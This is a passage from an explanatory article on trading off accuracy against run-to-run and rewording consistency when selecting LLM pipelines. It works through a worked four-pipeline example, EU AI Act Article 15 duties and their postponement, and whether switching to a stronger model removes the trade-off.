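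In a coding pipeline with good tests, variation between attempts can help. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, two attempts include at least one correct program 99% of the time, and the tests can find it. If instead the same 10% of tasks always fail, a second attempt doesn't help. Consistency therefore matters most where the pipeline's first answer is used without a check. Rabanser and colleagues make the related argument that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

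### Four ways to choose

An optimiser usually returns several candidates, so a developer needs a rule for choosing among them. In this invented set of four pipelines, none is better than another on both clean accuracy and flip rate, so all four are on the Pareto front.

| Pipeline | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | 78% | 16% |
| L | 85% | 82% | 10% |
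| M | 81% | 80% | 4% |
| N | 62% | 61% | 1% |

With a fixed weight $w$, the developer picks the pipeline with the highest value of accuracy minus $w$ times the flip rate. That pipeline is K if $w$ is below 0.75, M if $w$ is between 0.75 and 6.3, and N if $w$ is higher. It is never L, because L lies below the straight line between K and M on a graph of accuracy against flip rate. Yet L solves the most requests when more than 56% of them are perturbed. An automatic search with this objective can discard such a pipeline without the developer seeing it.

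The developer can set a minimum accuracy and choose the most stable pipeline that meets it. A minimum of 80% leads to M, and a minimum of 60% leads to N. With the lower minimum, the developer gives up 19 points of accuracy to reduce the flip rate from 4% to 1%. The minimum should also be well above the accuracy of a pipeline that always gives the same answer, since such a pipeline never flips and would be chosen if it met the minimum.

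One option is to set a maximum flip rate and choose the most accurate pipeline within it. A limit of 10% selects L, while a limit of 9% selects M, which is 4 points less accurate. Since 50 examples are too few to distinguish flip rates of 9% and 10%, the choice may depend on chance. A very strict limit leaves only N, or no pipeline. The limit may also exclude a pipeline for switching between wrong answers, which does not reduce accuracy.

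**A choice from the Pareto front.** A developer who sees all four candidates can notice that L loses 5 points of clean accuracy to gain 4 points of perturbed accuracy. But when scores are noisy, lucky candidates are more likely to appear on the front, and someone who chooses after seeing the results can justify almost any of them. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* guards against lucky candidates by calculating how much worse a candidate's energy score could get before another candidate beat it on both measures. It highlights an energy difference only if this margin is at least 40% or repeated measurements support the difference. Testing the chosen pipeline on new tasks would also expose a lucky score.

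The rules can be combined. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs and not merging the measures into one score. A developer could first remove candidates that miss a minimum or break a safety rule, then choose from the rest by expected harm over the real mix of requests. A minimum accuracy of 80% would remove N. If only accuracy matters, the developer would then choose K or L, depending on the share of perturbed requests. M would be the right choice only if consistency is valuable enough in itself to justify solving fewer requests than L in both conditions.

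### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the systems should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider who gives up some accuracy for stability would therefore have to declare the lower figure.

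These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally fall into either group.

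Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness, and it does not say how much of one a provider may give up for the other. It leaves the technical side of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. No known standard sets a maximum flip rate or accuracy loss for LLM pipelines, although one could appear before the duties apply. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

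Some older industries have numerical limits on dangerous failures rather than on average performance. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below $10^{-5}$, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No benchmark of a few hundred tasks could confirm rates that low. For now, a provider has to choose an acceptable margin of lost accuracy and be able to defend it, which would be easier if the provider set the margin in advance and gave reasons based on harm and on real requests.

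### Switching to a more capable model

A developer may be able to avoid any loss by switching to a stronger model. If that model solves more clean requests and more perturbed ones, $c$ is negative and the switch improves accuracy whatever the share of perturbed requests. In the clinical study, larger models tended to be both more accurate and more stable, and in AgentPerturb, more capable models tended to lose less.

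Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but argue that current models are far from perfectly accurate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs and five paraphrases of each task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Larger models were generally more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent over repeated runs. A larger model may therefore handle reworded tasks better but still give different results from run to run.

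However, their measures deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, which makes progress look smaller than it is for users. They define robustness to rewording as accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the original ones, with a maximum of 1. A model that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 90% to 81%, although the second is 27 points more accurate on the reworded requests. Accuracy on reworded requests can therefore rise substantially while the reliability score stays flat. The τ-bench results are also uncertain, because they cover only 26 tasks.

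A stronger model with a plain prompt therefore belongs among the candidates, with its price and response time counted against it. Some developers can't use one, for example because the pipeline has to run on a phone or because patient records must stay on a hospital's own computers. Those who switch should measure $c$ and $g$ again, since a stability term that was worth the accuracy it lost on the old model may gain almost nothing on the new one.
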